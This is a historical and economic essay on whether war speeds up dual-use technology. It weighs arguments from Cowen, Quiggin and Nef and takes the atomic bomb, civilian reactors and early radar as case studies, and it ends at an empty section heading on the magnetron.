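# Whether war accelerates the development of dangerous dual-use technology

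## What the claim says and how to test it

According to many popular histories, the two world wars and the Cold War gave the world nuclear energy, rockets, computers and radar years earlier than peace would have. Economic historians have argued for more than a century about whether war speeds up invention. Most of these technologies are dual-use, meaning they serve both civilian purposes and military or otherwise harmful ones. A reactor, for example, can produce electricity for a city or plutonium for weapons. The question matters for safety as well as economic growth, because if war or the fear of it brings a dangerous technology sooner, people have less time to learn how to control it.

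### The claim

The economist Tyler Cowen suggested in Marginal Revolution's *Is the lack of war hurting economic growth?* (2014) that a more peaceful world may have slower economic growth. His reason was that the possibility of war makes governments take basic decisions seriously, including how much to invest in science. His examples were nuclear power, the computer and the modern aircraft, all of which the American government pushed along to defeat the Axis powers or, later, to win the Cold War. He added that growth suffers where war is too likely and property too insecure.

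A looser version of the claim appears in War on the Rocks' *Ten Wartime Technologies at America's 250th* (2026), which collects ten essays on innovations "forged in wartime". Some of the examples fit that phrase badly. Blanchard's lathe, a machine for copying musket stocks, came after the War of 1812, and the US Army chose 100-octane fuel for its aircraft engines in 1936, when the country was at peace. The editors noticed that in most of the essays, the government's purchases and standards mattered as much as anything it invented.

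Writers on catastrophic risk make the same claim but draw a more pessimistic conclusion. In *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, a talk to the effective altruism movement, Brian Tse (2018) said that wars typically speed up technology, often with public money, and make countries more willing to take risks to be first. He called conflict between great powers, states with worldwide interests and the military strength to defend them against rivals, a risk factor. A risk factor raises the chance of several different catastrophes without being one itself, much as smoking raises the chance of several diseases.

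Stephen Clare, writing as poppinfresh (2022), was more guarded in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*. He argued that tension alone could speed up the development of military AI and new weapons of mass destruction, since leaders who expect a war make large and risky investments to get ahead. But he was unsure how big the effect is and thought tension may speed up defences too, so he left this pathway out of his numerical model of the risk. In *Great power conflict*, a later profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he still wrote only that high tension "could accelerate" new strategic technologies even if no war follows.

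### The sceptics' reply

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, answered the popular claim in a draft book section posted on the blog Crooked Timber in 2015. He granted that penicillin, nuclear energy, computers and jet aircraft all advanced quickly during the Second World War, but said scientists had already done the underlying research in the 1920s and 1930s, and the war supplied a massive push to apply it. His objection rests on opportunity cost, the value of what is given up when resources are used one way rather than another. He argued that the warring countries gave up, in large part, the very kind of research that had made these successes possible. War shifts effort from research to development. It also interrupts the careers of young scientists and kills some of them, including the physicist Harry Moseley, who died at Gallipoli in 1915.

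One of Quiggin's readers, signing as Zamfir, objected that wartime development used far more people and money than basic research had ever employed, so most of these resources must have come out of household consumption and postponed investment. Another argued that societies spend too little on science in peacetime, and that a war budget brings them closer to the right level, even if a civilian budget of the same size would do more good. These are fair objections about money and materials, but they are weaker for experienced scientists, who take years to train and cannot work on two projects full-time. How much a war sets back other research therefore depends a good deal on whether money and materials or experienced scientists were scarce.

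The older and broader sceptical case comes from John Nef, an economic historian at the University of Chicago. The German economist Werner Sombart had argued in 1913 that war and the preparation for war gave rise to the institutions of capitalism. Nef replied in *War and Human Progress* (1950), which Arthur Molella's obituary of him (SHOT, *John U. Nef*) describes as a response to the Second World War and the atomic bomb. *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (Ruttan, 2006) summarises Nef's thesis that the apparent link between war and economic development does not hold up under close study, because wartime governments' intensive weapons buying draws on knowledge accumulated earlier. The economic historian Joel Mokyr endorsed Nef in 1990 (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2013). Mokyr wrote that Sweden under Charles XII, France under Louis XIV and Prussia under Frederick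 the Great fought expensive wars and got few technological benefits from them, and that the balance is negative once the costs are counted.

Some of the evidence for the thesis comes from an earlier article by Nef, *Wars and the Rise of Industrial Civilization, 1640-1740* (1944). From about 1540 to 1640, Britain was largely at peace while the Continent fought, and English industry grew remarkably fast. After 1640 England went to war much more often, and its growth slowed. Scientists also did little for the armed forces, and Nef thought that those of Newton's age were seldom enthusiastic about such work. In 1711 the council of the Royal Society designed a three-decked warship of eighty guns, which was so unstable that the builders had to add a girdle to the hull.

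All this concerns a period when science had little to offer gunfounders or shipwrights, so it cannot settle what happened in the 1940s, when physicists could contribute far more. Proof is also difficult. In 1965, a reviewer of one of Nef's later books remarked in The New York Review of Books that showing that war never advanced economic progress is hardly simpler than showing that the medieval Church was a major cause of industry.

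### Speed and direction

Cowen and Quiggin are partly addressing different questions, because "war speeds up technology" can mean two things. Acceleration means that a technology arrives earlier than it would have without the war or rivalry. Redirection means that research effort moves from one field to another, whether or not the total grows. A war can redirect research without raising the total, and the favoured field will still accelerate. That field will show a burst of invention, but there may be no gain, or even a loss, across all fields combined. Economic growth depends on the combined result, while the danger from a particular weapon depends more on when it arrives, so Quiggin could be entirely right about the total while Tse was right about the weapon.

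Either statement needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the event in question. Ruttan takes his definition from the economic historian Robert Fogel, who compared what happened with what would have happened without some specified circumstance. That circumstance is hard to specify. Even if we suppose the Second World War never happened, we must still decide what governments would have spent on science in the 1940s. A commenter on Crooked Timber usefully distinguished what a society could have done with the resources from what it would have done. A claim about acceleration has to be based on what it would have done. A peacetime crash programme (one that spends heavily, often on several routes at once, to save time) could have produced most wartime inventions, but hardly any parliament would have voted the money.

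### Fighting, preparing and rivalry

The word "war" in these arguments covers at least three causes, which affect research differently. Fighting gives engineers quick feedback on what works and makes governments tolerate waste. It also destroys equipment. Allied bombs wrecked the early computers of the German engineer Konrad Zuse, whose work then stopped for years. Preparing for war brings orders and standards without the destruction, as with the Army's choice of fuel in 1936. Long rivalry without war can fund research for decades, which suits projects too slow to finish during a single war.

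Cowen distinguished the possibility of war from actual fighting, which he agreed brings death and destruction, and from the Keynesian argument that military spending puts people to work. Stian Westlake of the British innovation foundation Nesta went further in a reply, Nesta's *War*. The Cold War involved little intense fighting and a great deal of display, and Westlake thought it plausible that it was unusually innovative because little blood was shed. If he is right, the best evidence for the popular claim concerns rivalry and gives little support to the idea that fighting itself helps. Westlake added that the rivalry could have ended in nuclear war, and that a fair account of its benefits would average over all the possible outcomes, including that one.

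Tse's own example shows how easily the effects of war can be confused with the effects of fearing one. He cites India's nuclear weapons programme, which followed its 1962 war with China. That war was already over, so if it drove the programme at all, it did so by making India fear another war.

### From discovery to spread

A technology also passes through four stages: discovery of an effect, development of a working device that uses it, mass production, and spread to other users and countries. A war may speed up one stage and delay another. Most sceptics accept that war can speed up development and production but deny that it speeds up discovery.

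The stages are easy to confuse. Quiggin's draft credited the war with "hundreds of thousands" of jet aircraft, and his readers corrected this to thousands at most. The jet engine had completed development by 1945 but had barely entered mass production. 80,000 Hours illustrates the effects of Cold War tension with the world's stock of nuclear warheads, which rose from 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. Taken alone, that increase measures production, not whether anyone invented anything sooner. Spread can lag far behind the other stages. In the essays that War on the Rocks collected, the commercial payoff sometimes took decades.

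Ruttan recounts an American dispute of the 1960s in which the apparent importance of military need depended on which stage of research each side studied. A Defense Department study called HINDSIGHT looked back twenty years at the research behind twenty major weapons systems and concluded that military need had prompted most of the important steps. The National Science Foundation, which pays for civilian research, then commissioned two studies that looked back much further and found that earlier science with no military purpose had mattered far more. The two sides could both be right about the periods they studied, because twenty years covers most of a weapon's development but leaves out much of the discovery it depends on.

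### What the measures can show

The most direct evidence is the date a technology arrives. The stage of development has to be specified, because a first laboratory demonstration and a thousandth factory unit may be ten years apart. Arrival dates also don't measure what other fields lost.

Patents cover many fields, so they can show research shifting from one field to another, but they measure invention only roughly. *Innovation in times of Covid-19* (2022), a study of American patent applications, notes that some patents represent minor changes or ideas that would never work. Publications are a closer measure of discovery, and Griffith (1988) examined the effects of the world wars on scientific growth in *Derek Price's Puzzles*. Wartime secrecy distorts both counts, because a physicist who stops publishing may have stopped working or may be working harder on something secret.

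Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists use it as an indirect measure of technical progress, and the economic historian Alexander Field has applied it to American industry in the Second World War. It captures losses that a list of inventions would miss. But TFP also varies with shortages, rushed product changes and the training of new workers, and it is hard to apply to a bomb, which has no market price. Research spending measures inputs rather than results. By Ruttan's figures, defence and defence-related work took at least two thirds of American federal R&D spending in almost every year after the Second World War. This is good evidence of where research effort went, but poor evidence of how fast technology developed.

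For any of these measures, the proper comparison is between wartime development and a peaceful path that starts from the same scientific discovery. A historian has to reconstruct that path from projects already under way, from work in neutral countries, or from similar inventions that no army wanted. Comparing the years before a war with the years during it misleads when the science was already mature enough to use. Suppose that physicists discover an effect one year before a war and engineers build a device from it five years later, before the war ends. The war seems to have produced the device because none existed beforehand, but nobody could have built one before the discovery, even in wartime.

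A further problem is that war and invention may share causes. A. C. F. Beales's review of *War and Human Progress* quotes Nef as saying that modern war and industrialism are "joint products of the same historical forces". If so, bigger wars and faster invention will appear together even where neither causes the other.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how redirection can increase military research. A country has 100 units of research effort, and 10 per cent of it is military. When war comes, total effort rises to 120 units and the military share rises to 60 per cent. Military effort grows from 10 units to 72, which is 7.2 times its earlier level. Civilian effort falls from 90 units to 48, or 53 per cent of what it was.

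Extra researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for the same experiments, so a field's pace grows more slowly than its effort. Suppose that pace grows with the square root of effort. Military work, with 7.2 times its old effort, then runs about 2.7 times as fast, and a project that would have taken 20 years takes about 7.5. Civilian work, with 0.53 times its old effort, runs at about 73 per cent of its old pace, and a 20-year project takes about 27 years.

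| Invented case | Total effort | Military share | 20-year military project | 20-year civilian project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 100 | 10% | 20 years | 20 years |
| More research, same shares | 120 | 10% | 18.3 years | 18.3 years |
| Same total, new shares | 100 | 60% | 8.2 years | 30 years |
| Both changes | 120 | 60% | 7.5 years | 27.4 years |

Almost all of the military gain comes from the change in shares. Overall progress in the country may even be slower. Weighted by each field's prewar size, the average pace falls to about 93 per cent of its prewar level, although total effort has risen by a fifth.

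The answer is sensitive to the square root, which is an assumption. The weapon would take under three years if pace rose in proportion to effort, and about twelve if pace rose only with the fourth root of effort. In each case the weapon would arrive years early, even if the country had not increased its total number of researchers.

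## Money, urgency and parallel effort in the making of the atomic bomb

People who argue that war accelerates technology cite the atomic bomb more often than any other example. The key discovery came nine months before the war in Europe began, and the first device exploded a month before Japan surrendered. This timing encourages a misleading before-and-after comparison. To judge what the war added, we have to know how far physicists had got without it.

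### What physicists knew before the war

The bomb depends on fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing energy, and on a chain reaction, in which each split nucleus releases new neutrons that split others. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, traces both ideas to peacetime. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in London in 1933, though he knew of no element that would sustain one. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in uranium in December 1938, and the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks. After news of fission spread, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. By late April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had published measurements showing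 that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction.

The war had nothing to do with the discovery of fission. Fermi's team had split uranium in 1934 without realising it. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) thinks that if Hahn's group had missed fission, someone else would soon have found it, probably in Paris or Berkeley. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote after the war that his own people would have found it within a few weeks. But politics did affect where the physicists were. Szilard and Frisch, like many others who later worked on the bomb, had left the German-speaking world because of Hitler.

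In 1939 nobody had reason to believe that a bomb was practical. That May, Francis Perrin, one of Joliot-Curie's associates, published an estimate of the critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium that will sustain a chain reaction. His estimate was 44 tons, or 13 with a surrounding layer to reflect neutrons back, which would have made a bomb too heavy for any aircraft to carry.

### From a memorandum to full commitment

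The first American effort was slow. Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939, and in October the government set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs. By Ord's figures, the programme spent about $15 million over the next three years.

In February 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Britain, made the calculation that changed the outlook. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, and only 0.7 per cent is the lighter isotope uranium-235, which splits much more readily. Frisch and Peierls asked what would happen in nearly pure uranium-235 if the neutrons were fast. Other physicists had assumed slow neutrons, because nuclei absorb them more easily, but a bomb that relied on slow neutrons would blow itself apart before much of the uranium had split. For fast neutrons they estimated a critical mass of "a pound or two". This was far too low, as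 Little Boy, the uranium bomb the Americans dropped on Hiroshima, contained 64 kilograms. But it was close enough to show that a bomber could carry the weapon.

The Frisch-Peierls memorandum to the British government argued that no shelter would protect people against such a bomb, so if Germany had one, the best reply was to threaten it with another. Frisch later explained why he had not dropped the matter: "We were at war, and the idea was reasonably obvious." The British government set up the MAUD Committee to study the proposal. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 and that a plant costing $20 million could make ten bombs a year. The American uranium plants eventually cost more than forty times as much. Had the estimate been accurate, perhaps no government would have started.

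Briggs filed the British report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered, and told Lawrence about the results. Wellerstein regards this British push as decisive. By early 1941 the Uranium Committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but a long way off, and he thinks it unlikely that the United States would have had one by the summer of 1945 if that conclusion had stood. Vannevar Bush, who headed the civilian war research office OSRD, then took the work away from the committee. According to a timeline in *Nuclear History, Politics, and Futures from (A)toms-to(Z)oom* (2021), an account of a university course, Bush met the leading scientists on 6 December 1941 and gave each method of separating uranium its own leader.

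The Americans reorganised the project the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, while their country was still formally at peace. They acted on British research and out of fear of a German bomb. Britain was already at war, but that had not been enough to hurry it into building plants. Full American commitment took most of another year. The Army took over the project in August 1942, and in September General Leslie Groves became the project's head and obtained the highest priority for materials.

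### What the money bought

The first atomic bomb came six and a half years after the discovery of fission. Ord divides this period into half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment. In the last three years the programme spent about $1.8 billion, more than a hundred times what it spent in the previous three. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of American GDP. In June of that year the programme employed a little over 125,000 people, nearly one in every thousand Americans.

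The whole programme cost as much as nine days of American war spending, and the armed forces spent almost three times as much on clothing. A civilian government would still have found it hard to justify. Bush gave Roosevelt an estimate of $400 million in December 1942, and the final bill was about $2 billion (Wellerstein, 2013, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*). The early money came from funds that the president could spend at his discretion, and officials turned away congressmen who asked about it. In peacetime, an appropriations committee could have stopped the project at each overrun, but the war removed that check as well as supplying the money.

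Most of the money went on construction. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State took about 80 per cent of the total, while the laboratory at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs, took 4 per cent. Of the four stages of a technology, wartime spending went mainly to development and production, as the sceptics would expect.

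The dollar figures understate how much the project took from other work, though. Scientific work made up only 8 per cent of the cost, but the Atomic Heritage Foundation estimates that between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists took part. No country could have trained many more first-rate physicists in six years, and radar and other military projects needed the same people.

### Buying time with parallel routes

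The two possible materials for a bomb were uranium-235 and plutonium, and at first nobody knew how to produce either in quantity. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to uranium-238, so engineers had to separate the two by their tiny difference in mass. They could pump uranium gas through fine barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly faster (gaseous diffusion), bend a beam of charged uranium in a magnetic field (electromagnetic separation), spin the gas in a centrifuge, or use a difference in temperature (thermal diffusion). Plutonium is a different element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor, so chemists can separate it from uranium by ordinary, if dangerous, methods.

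When the Army took over, all of this was uncertain. Chemists in Chicago had produced about two millionths of a gram of purified plutonium oxide, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021). No reactor worked, and it was unclear whether a gaseous diffusion plant ever would, according to the account of the American precedent in *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*. The committee in charge considered backing only Lawrence's electromagnetic method, but the chemist James Conant, Bush's deputy, talked its members out of it, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website.

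Pursuing several routes to a bomb at once makes it more likely that one will work soon. If a country has four independent routes, each with an even chance of working within three years, pursuing all four at once reduces the chance of having no bomb after three years from one in two to one in sixteen. Trying them one after another is cheaper, because work can stop at the first success, but it can take twelve years. The actual gain was smaller because the real routes shared scientists and a supply of uranium, but a government that fears defeat will pay a great deal to avoid a long delay.

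The Americans also saved time by skipping steps. On 12 November 1942 the project's military committee approved going directly to full-scale plants for gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation. Three weeks later, Fermi's group in Chicago ran the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which opened the way to making plutonium by the kilogram.

Several of these parallel efforts proved useful in ways that nobody had planned. Gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and thermal diffusion each worked best at a different level of enrichment, so late in the war engineers ran them in series. Plutonium from reactors contained an impurity, plutonium-240, that can set off the chain reaction too early. This ruled out using plutonium in the simple gun design, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of material into another. Los Alamos had to develop implosion instead, in which shaped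 explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. If implosion had failed, the uranium bomb would still have been available.

Los Alamos tested a plutonium device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, before the Americans dropped the uranium bomb on 6 August and the plutonium bomb on 9 August. Ord finds it remarkable that the two routes finished within three days of each other, but that gap is between the dates the bombs were dropped. The uranium route was insurance in case the plutonium route failed. In hindsight, it did not bring the first nuclear explosion forward, although it cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs.

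The electromagnetic plant is the clearest example of trading money for time. It took 24 per cent of the budget, and in the first half of 1945 it produced about 6 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a month. By mid-1945 gaseous diffusion had proved cheaper, and soon after the war the government declared the electromagnetic plant obsolete and began to close it.

### The abandoned centrifuge

Haste also had drawbacks, and the usual example is the abandonment of the centrifuge. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules move towards the wall, and the lighter ones can be drawn off near the middle. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia had separated isotopes this way in the 1930s, and many American scientists at first thought it the most promising method. Ord calls giving it up too early one of the programme's "only mistakes".

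The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a much bolder claim in *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, an interview with Scientific American. He said that six more months of work would have solved the centrifuge's engineering problems "without question" and given the United States a bomb in the spring of 1944. He got the idea at a lunch with the physicist Edward Teller, who told him that Groves's choice of gaseous diffusion had delayed the end of the war by about a year. Benford was promoting a novel on this premise, and its hero was his father-in-law, Karl Cohen, who had worked out much of the theory of the centrifuge. That doesn't make him wrong, and he is right that gaseous diffusion was no safer a choice in 1942, since its barriers did not yet exist and took two more years to develop.

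According to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*, planners in early 1942 expected 6,000 centrifuges to yield 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. By the autumn, Beams's machine was separating only 60 per cent of what theory predicted, and the same output seemed to require as many as 25,000 machines. The manufacturer, Westinghouse, was also struggling with violent vibrations, leaking seals and failing motors, shafts and bearings. The November decision left the centrifuge with only limited research money.

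Later centrifuge results were better. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp 2009) describes a trial that started in August 1943 and ran for 93 days. In December an oil leak led to a crash at full speed, and three weeks later Harold Urey, who directed the enrichment work, ended the programme in favour of gaseous diffusion. *The American Gas Centrifuge* (Waters 2003) puts the efficiency of the wartime machines at between 80 and 90 per cent of theory. *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project* (Reed) reports, from Army documents, that by early 1944 engineers had tested a full-scale prototype at close to production speed. This test is the best support for the view that the Army gave up too soon.

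The planners' own numbers show that centrifuges would not have produced enough uranium-235 for a bomb like Little Boy by the spring of 1944. Westinghouse had said that it could deliver 1,000 centrifuges a month, starting six months after an order. If Benford's six months of extra work had succeeded and the government had placed the order in mid-May 1943, the first machines would have arrived in mid-November. Even if each had run perfectly from the day it arrived, at the rate the planners had first hoped for, the plant would have made only about 11 kilograms of uranium-235 by the end of May 1944, compared with the roughly 51 kilograms in Little Boy.

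| Assumption about the centrifuges | Enough uranium-235 for a bomb |
|---|---|
| Original hopes met, bomb uses half as much uranium as Little Boy | September 1944 |
| Original hopes met, bomb like Little Boy | January 1945 |
| Performance as estimated in autumn 1942, bomb like Little Boy | April 1946 |

The centrifuge might have saved some months, then, and the first two dates assume that thousands of new machines never broke down.

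A better case against the Army is Ord's view that the wartime teams settled on a basic centrifuge design too early and then kept adjusting it. Westinghouse's longest machine had a rotor over 11 feet long, weighed 3,200 pounds and ran on a steam turbine. After the war, a Soviet team that included captured German and Austrian specialists developed a very different design. One of those specialists, Gernot Zippe, reproduced it in Virginia in the late 1950s. His version had a thin 13-inch rotor that stood on a small pivot, with a magnet steadying the top, and it used less than 10 watts. It did less than half the work of the wartime machine, but it was so cheap to run that using thousands of them was practical. Ord notes that these improvements relied on engineering techniques that already existed. Urgency makes settling on a design too early more likely, because starting again looks slower than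 fixing the existing machine. Dropping the centrifuge may still have been the right decision for anyone who wanted a bomb by 1945.

### Five countries at war and one bomb

All five major powers that Ord compares had some kind of nuclear programme during the war, but only one built an atomic bomb. This suggests that war by itself was not enough to produce one.

| Country | Wartime effort | What held it back | First bomb |
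|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1.8 billion in the last three years | Three slow years under a weak committee | 1945 |
| Britain | Ahead on theory until 1941 | Too few resources; joined the American project | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | About 20 scientists in 1943 | German invasion, little uranium, a mistaken reactor design | 1949 |
| Germany | Secret Army project from 1939 | Lost scientists, an error about graphite, no decision to expand | None |
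| Japan | About 100 researchers | Little uranium, only moderate political support | None |

Germany is the most instructive case because it started early and had the means. Its War Office set up a secret project in April 1939, and by Ord's account Germany spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. German physicists understood the value of plutonium by July 1940. In April 1942, three months before the Americans did, they showed that a reactor experiment could produce more neutrons than it absorbed.

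The Germans also made a simple error in choosing a moderator, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. The best candidates were graphite and heavy water. The Germans measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because their sample was impure, and ruled it out. They then depended on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The British made the same mistake about graphite, but the Americans corrected them. Germany had also driven out half of the nuclear physicists whose work appeared in the scientific literature before 1933, and some of them were now helping its enemies.

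*How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, by Popp, de Klerk and Reed, uses the costs and staffing of the Manhattan Project to estimate what Germany could have built. It concludes that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, but could have built a few plutonium bombs if it had started a serious effort by about the middle of 1940. Germany had no equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to prompt such a decision. It continued its centrifuge work after the Americans had stopped theirs, but achieved little. *SWU for You and Me* (2009) repeats a claim from a Manhattan Project document that by 1945 German centrifuges were producing 50 grams a day of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. If the claim is true, Germany was producing less than 3 kilograms of uranium-235 a year and would have needed almost two decades to make enough for a bomb like Little Boy.

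In the other countries, the fighting hindered work on the bomb. The Soviet government gave its programme a much lower priority after the German invasion in 1941. France, which had done important early work, fell in June 1940. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), the British could not spare the resources for a full programme while they were fighting for survival, and reluctantly accepted American leadership. The United States had the advantage of fighting from a distance, with factories that no enemy could bomb.

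All five countries were at war, so war does not explain why the Americans succeeded. Wealth, safety, refugee scientists, British help and a firm political decision explain it better. But war probably explains why so many governments looked into fission so soon, and why the richest of them was prepared to pay for plants before anyone knew they would work. We cannot tell whether a country could have built the bomb in peacetime, because the comparison includes no country at peace with the same resources.

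One country's success also sped up programmes that had fallen behind. The Soviet government expanded its project as soon as Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible, and its spies saved it an estimated one to two years.

### When would a bomb have come in peacetime?

Few people who know the subject will say when the bomb would have been built in a world at peace. Wellerstein calls the related question of what would have happened without Einstein "kind of a silly question", since nobody can change one fact about the past and know what else would follow. He thinks the Americans would probably have had no bomb by mid-1945 without the British push, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that they could have built one during the war without British help. Both judgements assume that the war still happened, and neither writer gives a date for a world without it.

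Participants' judgments are no more reliable. Groves described British assistance as "helpful but not vital", but also wrote that without British interest "there probably would have been no atomic bomb to drop on Hiroshima". He ran the project and could not settle how much one ally had affected it, so we should not expect much precision about what would have happened without the project.

Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project*, a self-described speculative opinion piece, sets out a full alternative history in which Germany recovers from the Depression, Hitler never takes power, and there is no war. No government sees a reason to spend heavily on the fission experiments of 1938 and 1939. Universities and institutes build research reactors over several years, engineers look for ways to make cheap electricity, and military uses come later. This is plausible, but the absence of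 Hitler would not have guaranteed a peaceful world. Stalin would still have been in power, and even a tense peace could have led to a bomb project.

In its first three years the American programme spent about $5 million a year. At that rate it would have needed over 350 years to spend what the bomb finally cost. Slower methods would have been cheaper, and the plutonium route alone accounted for only about a quarter of the total. Even so, the date of a peacetime bomb depends almost entirely on when some government would have decided to build the plants, which we cannot work out from the physics.

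Later bombs are a rough guide to when one would have been built without the war. Britain tested its first bomb seven years after Hiroshima, France fifteen and China nineteen. All three feared rivals and knew from the start that a bomb would work, and Britain had scientists who had helped to build one. A peaceful world would have lacked both the proof and the threat, which suggests a later date. But any reactor that burns natural uranium makes plutonium, whatever its purpose, so a bomb would have become much cheaper than it was in 1942 once several countries were running reactors.

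These considerations suggest that without the war, the bomb would have arrived some time between 1950 and the mid-1960s, roughly five to twenty years later than it did. This range is a reasoned guess, and someone who weighed the same facts differently could fairly choose a date outside it. It is much safer to say that the bomb would have come later than to say how much later, because it is hard to imagine a peaceful history in which anyone builds industrial plants for an untested weapon by 1945.

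### Reactors for submarines and for cities

Civilian nuclear power is the peaceful technology that people most often credit to the bomb project. The war clearly brought forward the first reactor, which was a step towards plutonium, but the idea of using fission for power did not depend on the bomb. All five powers began work on reactors, partly as a source of energy, before they knew that reactors could make material for a weapon. Waters recounts that in 1940 the head of the Naval Research Laboratory visited Beams in Virginia because he wanted a uranium reactor to drive a submarine.

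Nuclear electricity came later and followed military purposes. Britain opened Calder Hall in 1956, mainly to make plutonium for weapons, and sold the electricity as a by-product. In the United States, according to Ruttan, the path began in 1950, when the Navy decided to use a light-water reactor in its first nuclear submarine. This type of reactor uses ordinary water as both the moderator, which slows the neutrons, and the coolant, which carries away the heat. It is compact for the power it produces, which matters far more in a submarine than on land. The Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled both military and civilian nuclear work, then joined with an electricity company to build a light-water reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. In 1962 the country had seven prototype power stations with different coolants and moderators. By the mid-1960s the experiments had ended, and two light-water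 designs, from Westinghouse and General Electric, had become the standard.

The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that this was a case of lock-in, in which an early lead keeps a technology dominant even if a rival might have been better. His argument relies on learning by doing, the fall in cost or time per unit as a producer gains experience. Suppose costs fall by 10 per cent each time the number of reactors built doubles, and the first reactor costs 100 with design A but 90 with design B. If the Navy has already paid for eight reactors of design A, the cost of A has fallen to about 73, and an electricity company that needs one reactor will sensibly choose it. That purchase makes A cheaper still, while B never gets the orders that would have brought its cost down to about 66 after eight reactors. The industry therefore ends up with the more expensive design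 even though each buyer made a reasonable choice.

In Cowan's history, the Navy's early choice and heavy spending gave light-water reactors a head start, and they were entrenched by the time other designs were ready for the market. The sequence of events fits this account well, but it is harder to show that one of the losing designs would have been better. Canada went on building heavy-water reactors and Britain built a series of gas-cooled ones, so both designs had long trials outside the United States, and neither displaced light water. A defender of Cowan can reply that these trials came too late and on too small a scale to overcome the head start the Navy had given light water. Slow Boring favours molten-salt reactors, whose fuel is already liquid and so cannot melt down, but nobody has built enough of them to know what they would cost.

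The naval origin of light-water reactors also does not fully explain why American nuclear power stopped growing. According to Ruttan, concerns about safety, health and the environment had halted that growth by the end of the 1970s, and light-water reactors were no longer commercially viable in the United States. A different design would have faced some of the same opposition, particularly from people who associated all reactors with bombs. Military money probably led to power reactors sooner, but it also meant that the Navy had chosen the leading design before any electricity company had to pay for one.

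## Research run by contract and the development of radar

The atomic bomb needed plants that hardly any government would have paid for in peacetime. Radar needed far less money, and engineers in four countries had working sets or prototypes before the war began, so it is a better test of whether fighting or the fear of it sped up development. A radar set sends out radio waves and detects their echoes from ships or aircraft, using the delay to measure distance.

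### Radar before the war

*Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2015) begins its history of radar in 1904, when the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer demonstrated a device that detected passing objects by the radio waves they reflected. He hoped shipping lines would use it to prevent collisions. They were impressed but did not buy it, because capital was scarce and their crews could already contact other ships by wireless.

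By the early 1930s, engineers in Germany, Britain, the United States and Japan were all working on radar. The British effort grew out of fear of bombers, which had attacked British cities in the First World War. The Air Ministry set up a committee under the chemist Henry Tizard, which first met in January 1935 and looked into ideas including electromagnetic death rays. Robert Watson Watt, who ran the Radio Research Laboratory, found that a death ray would need far too much power. But his staff remembered that Post Office engineers had noticed a radio beam bouncing off an aircraft. His colleague Arnold Wilkins wrote up a scheme for detecting bombers this way, and the two men tested it successfully that February.

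Air Vice-Marshal Hugh Dowding provided £12,300 at once, and in December the Treasury provided £60,000 for five stations to protect the Thames Estuary. By September 1939, 18 stations, known as Chain Home, ran from the English Channel to the Scottish border. By then the government had placed radar contracts worth £10 million, about 800 times Dowding's first payment, and Britain had not yet fought a battle.

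Radar development was less even in the other countries. German sets were technically the best in the world, and in 1936 the German Navy decided to fit radar to all its cruisers and battleships, but the Navy hid its aircraft-warning radar from the Luftwaffe until 1938. In the United States, engineers at the Naval Research Laboratory detected an aircraft a mile away in late 1934, and their set detected aircraft 48 miles away in sea trials in 1939. The Japanese services experimented with radar throughout the later 1930s but did not commit seriously to it until war had broken out in Europe.

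The war did not cause the invention of radar. Fear of bombing only partly explains it, because the Americans got similar results at about the same time with little money and no sense of urgency. Radio engineering had reached much the same point in all four countries, which probably explains the timing better than any threat does.

The threat mattered more at the next stage, which was turning the device into a working defence. In 1939 German and American prototypes outperformed almost every British set, but only Britain had a system for using radar. From 1936 Dowding and Tizard had scientists and air force officers at Biggin Hill airfield work out together how to weed out contradictory reports, plot the bombers' course and guide fighters to meet them. They had expected the work to take a few months, but it took two years.

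The Americans learned at Pearl Harbor that a good radar set was worth little without such a system. An Army radar on Oahu detected the Japanese aircraft at close to its maximum range of 150 miles, and its operators tracked them for almost half an hour. Only two people were on duty at the information centre, and the senior one assumed the reported aircraft were American bombers.

### What the magnetron changed

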